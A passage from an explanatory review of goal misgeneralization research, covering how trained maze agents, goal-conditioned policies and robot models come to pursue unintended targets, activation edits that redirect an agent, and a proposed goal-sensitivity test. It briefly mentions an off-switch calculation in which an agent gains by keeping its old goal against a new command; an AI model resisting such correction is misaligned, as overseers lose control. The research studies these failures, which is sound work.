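Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It represents an object as a list φ of ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape, and gives the object the value v = φ · Sw. The list w contains ten numbers that change during the simulated training. The matrix S is the same for all agents and describes how readily they learn each feature and confuse it with others. Training on an object g changes w until the value of g reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. If all values start at zero, any other object φ′ ends up with the value

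v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g)

The fraction measures how similar the other object is to g, as the network treats them. The fitted values of S give these results:

| Trained on | Same shape, in blue | Red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63% of the trained object's value | 25% |
| Red diamond | 42% | 47% |

The model reproduces the difference between the two agents. Shape dominates after training on the red cross, whereas colour matters slightly more than shape after training on the red diamond.

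With 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 88% of the clear-cut pairs. A version that used only the last stage of training predicted it in 77%. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figures are 79% and 72%. A version that included both stages but left out their order did almost as well as the full model, so the order effects are real but account for little of the variation. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance.

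The results bear on Thorstad's dispute with Krakovna and Kramar over how training selects among the goals it could produce. When the only object in the maze is a red cross, an agent earns full reward whether its goal is to reach crosses, red things or red crosses. Training did not select among these goals at random, which supports Thorstad. It also often selected a goal that a designer who wanted red crosses would not have chosen.

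The evidence comes from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent. The importance of shape may be specific to image networks of this type, and the agent that chose the yellow gem shows that colour can matter more than shape. However, the two findings are not directly comparable, because the red, green and blue in the new experiments each use one colour channel, whereas yellow uses two.

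### Redirecting an agent by editing its activations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Mini and colleagues tested it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside the top right five-by-five region and the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split at some square.

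The agent reached the cheese in 71% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even when the analysis controlled for the number of steps. Discounting would explain why an agent prefers a target it can reach in fewer steps, but not why it prefers one that is close in a straight line and far away by the available route. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby prompts the agent to pursue it, and that the network has several goals whose influence depends on the situation.

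About halfway through the network, an image of the maze has become 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *activations*. In 11 of these grids, high values appear at the location of the cheese. To test whether these 11 grids affect behaviour, the experimenters replaced their values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

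They then redirected the agent by setting a single activation to a high value at a chosen location. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. This is a form of retargeting, the property in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, though nobody had designed the network to have an adjustable target.

The control was only partial. Mini and colleagues measured it as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.65 when they edited one grid and 0.70 when they edited all 11. At 0.65 per move, an agent has about a 1% chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move, although it can recover from mistakes. Squares far from the usual route to the top right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also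 track the cheese.

Broader edits worked in only one direction. The experimenters measured the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference from the network's activations made the agent less likely to seek cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent more likely to do so. In a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. A way to strengthen a goal in a network therefore doesn't guarantee a way to weaken it.

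### What an explicit goal input changes

Cheese in the image acts as a kind of command, because moving it can change where the agent goes. But the agent also responds to the corner, and nothing in its input specifies which one is the target. An explicit goal input specifies which target the user means, but training can still produce a network that ignores this input, responds to something that usually accompanies it, or fails when the goal is unusual.

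Suppose the agent in the eight-square maze receives its commanded square as an input, and a lamp always lights that square during training. Following the command and following the lamp earn the same reward. To tell which one the agent learned to follow, an experimenter has to command one square and light another, such as C1 and A3. Hindsight relabelling should make the lamp a less reliable cue, because it changes the command in the stored record but leaves the lamp where it was. This prediction follows from the method but has not been tested.

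No published experiment appears to train an agent by reinforcement learning to reach commanded states and then put the command in conflict with a cue that used to coincide with it. The closest is a small study, *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023), though it does not isolate such a conflict. In its simple environment, an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often impossible to explain. Dorn and colleagues propose that subtle features of the environment act as an unintended goal input, which they call *implicit goal conditioning*. This fits the cheese-seeking network, in which distances helped to predict the choice of target.

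### Commands that change

A simpler test is to change only the goal input of a trained agent. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* does this with agents that receive a direction and a distance to the goal, measured in a learned representation instead of physical space. The experimenters tested three trained policies on a wheeled robot in a simulated U-shaped maze, with 42 start-goal pairs and four initial headings. The robot succeeded 45.8% of the time with the correct direction and 0.2% with the direction reversed. Using another goal's direction or setting the direction to zero also reduced success substantially.

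The same thing happened when a robot had to push a puck. Reversing the direction lowered success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often. These agents depend on their goal input. But the experiment measured success at the original goal, so it doesn't show whether the robot reaches the target that the new input describes. The experiment also had no other cue pointing to a target.

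A command can also change partway through an episode. An agent with memory might then keep pursuing the old goal, especially if its goal never changed mid-episode during training. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) tested this on 500 tasks in a simulated world, each with a single goal condition. The agent pursued one goal for half the length of a normal episode. The experimenters then gave it a different goal and scored it over another full episode length. For comparison, they ran the same agent with its memory wiped when the goal changed. The two scores were almost the same, even though the agent had never experienced a mid-episode goal change in training.

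This test is good evidence that a trained agent can accept a new command without retraining. It is weaker evidence about an agent that would gain by keeping its old goal. In the test, the experimenters changed the goal directly, and the other players did nothing. In the earlier off-switch calculation, the agent does gain by keeping its old goal when the objective continues to reward the original target.

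### Commands that conflict with a familiar scene

Researchers have studied conflicts between a command and a cue more in robots that follow written instructions. These instructions are not target states, and most of these robots learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, so the results apply here only by analogy. But they show in detail how a network given an explicit command can fail to follow it.

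In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) first tested the robot model π0.5 without instructions. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded 97% of the time with instructions and 52% without them. In many scenes, the robot had learned only one task, so the camera image was enough to identify it. In the part of the benchmark where tasks share a scene and only the instruction distinguishes them, it succeeded 10% of the time without instructions. A high score on the other parts is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows commands.

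They then built 50 tasks in which a familiar scene came with a new but feasible instruction. A robot that had always picked up one object in a scene might now have to pick up another that had only been in the background. For three robot models, the experimenters recorded how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the old one:

| Robot model | Completed the instructed task | Completed the familiar task |
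|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 79% |
| π0 | 10% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 13% | 61% |

The robots were clearly capable in these scenes, because they often completed the old task. To test whether the familiar object was distracting them, Fang and colleagues removed it from one group of scenes and kept the instructions the same. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, which suggests that many of the failures came from pursuing the wrong target. But the robots still failed 60% of the time without the object, so they also had trouble understanding or carrying out the new instructions.

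The proposed remedy compares the robot's action with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

action = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

If the robot would move 2 cm to the left without an instruction, and the instruction to pick up an object on the right reduces this to 1 cm, then setting ω = 3 makes it move 1 cm to the right. For π0.5, the best version of this method raised success on the instructed tasks from 13% to 22% and lowered completion of the familiar tasks from 61% to 36%, so the robot still did the familiar task more often than the instructed one.

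Exaggerating a command's effect helps only if that effect is right. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes a robot that ignores its instruction from one that uses the instruction to retrieve a familiar movement. If the cup was always on the left in training, "pick up the cup" can come to mean "reach left". The robot still responds differently to different instructions, but it reaches for the wrong place once somebody moves the cup. In π0.5 and related models, attention to the object's name follows the object when it moves, yet a direct link from the instruction to the action can still favour the old movement. Finding the right location inside a network therefore does not show that the network uses it to act. Strengthening the instruction may also strengthen the direct link to the old movement.

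Changing the training data can make an agent depend more on the command it is given. *CAST* (2025) describes a robot policy that learned from recorded actions labelled afterwards with the tasks they accomplished. It navigated well but largely ignored language, because avoiding collisions was often sufficient. Adding examples of other things the robot could have done in the same situations improved its response to instructions and doubled the success rate in manipulation scenes with distracting objects.

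Target coordinates don't automatically prevent such habits. In *A Fully Controllable Agent in the Path Planning using Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent was commanded to pass through a series of sub-goals. When its training data consisted of trips that went mainly left and up, the agent went left even though its sub-goals were on the right, probably because it had learned little from the data about travelling the other way. This is closer to a lack of skill than to a wrong target, but an observer who tested only sub-goals on the left would have thought the agent was following its commands.

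Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning should be less prone to these failures when targets are drawn at random, because the agent is then given many different targets in the same scene and does badly if it ignores them. The risk returns when the agent can predict the target from the training scene.

### Measuring goal sensitivity on a trained agent

Goal sensitivity, the average advantage of commanding a goal over giving a random command, is one way to test for all these failures. Modirshanechi and colleagues define it mathematically but do not measure it on a trained network. To measure it, an experimenter can give the agent each command from the same starting states and record how well it does at every target, including the ones it wasn't told to reach. Each run can be scored against all the targets, so a test with N targets needs N sets of runs rather than N².

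Here is an invented example. A robot arm has to put a block into one of four bins, and each attempt ends with the block in a bin. The experimenter gives each command 100 times:

| Command | Block in A | Block in B | Block in C | Block in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 30 | 65 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| D | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The arm obeys in 225 of the 400 attempts, or 56%, so its goal sensitivity is 0.56 − 0.25 = 0.31.

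Unlike this average, the table shows that bin A attracts the block under every command, as the familiar object did in the tests by Fang and colleagues. The command for D has almost no effect of its own, and the arm usually delivers the block competently to A. If the commands had no effect at all, all four rows would be about the same. If the arm confused B with C, the high numbers in those two rows would be swapped. If it were merely clumsy, the block would often end up outside the bins, so a real experiment should include a column for attempts that reach no target.

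The comparison for D also needs more data. In 100 attempts under each command, the block ends up in D 10 times under the command for D and 5 times under the command for C, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Running thousands of attempts is easy in simulation but slow on a physical arm.

One table can't show whether the arm follows the command or a cue that always accompanies it, such as the lamp in the maze example. The experimenter has to repeat the test with a lamp on each bin in turn, giving 16 combinations of command and lamp position. The arm is following the command if it puts the block in the commanded bin wherever the lamp is, and following the lamp if it puts the block in the bin with the lamp, however high its original score was. The same design works for a familiar object, a usual location or an early training goal, but only if the experimenter varies it.
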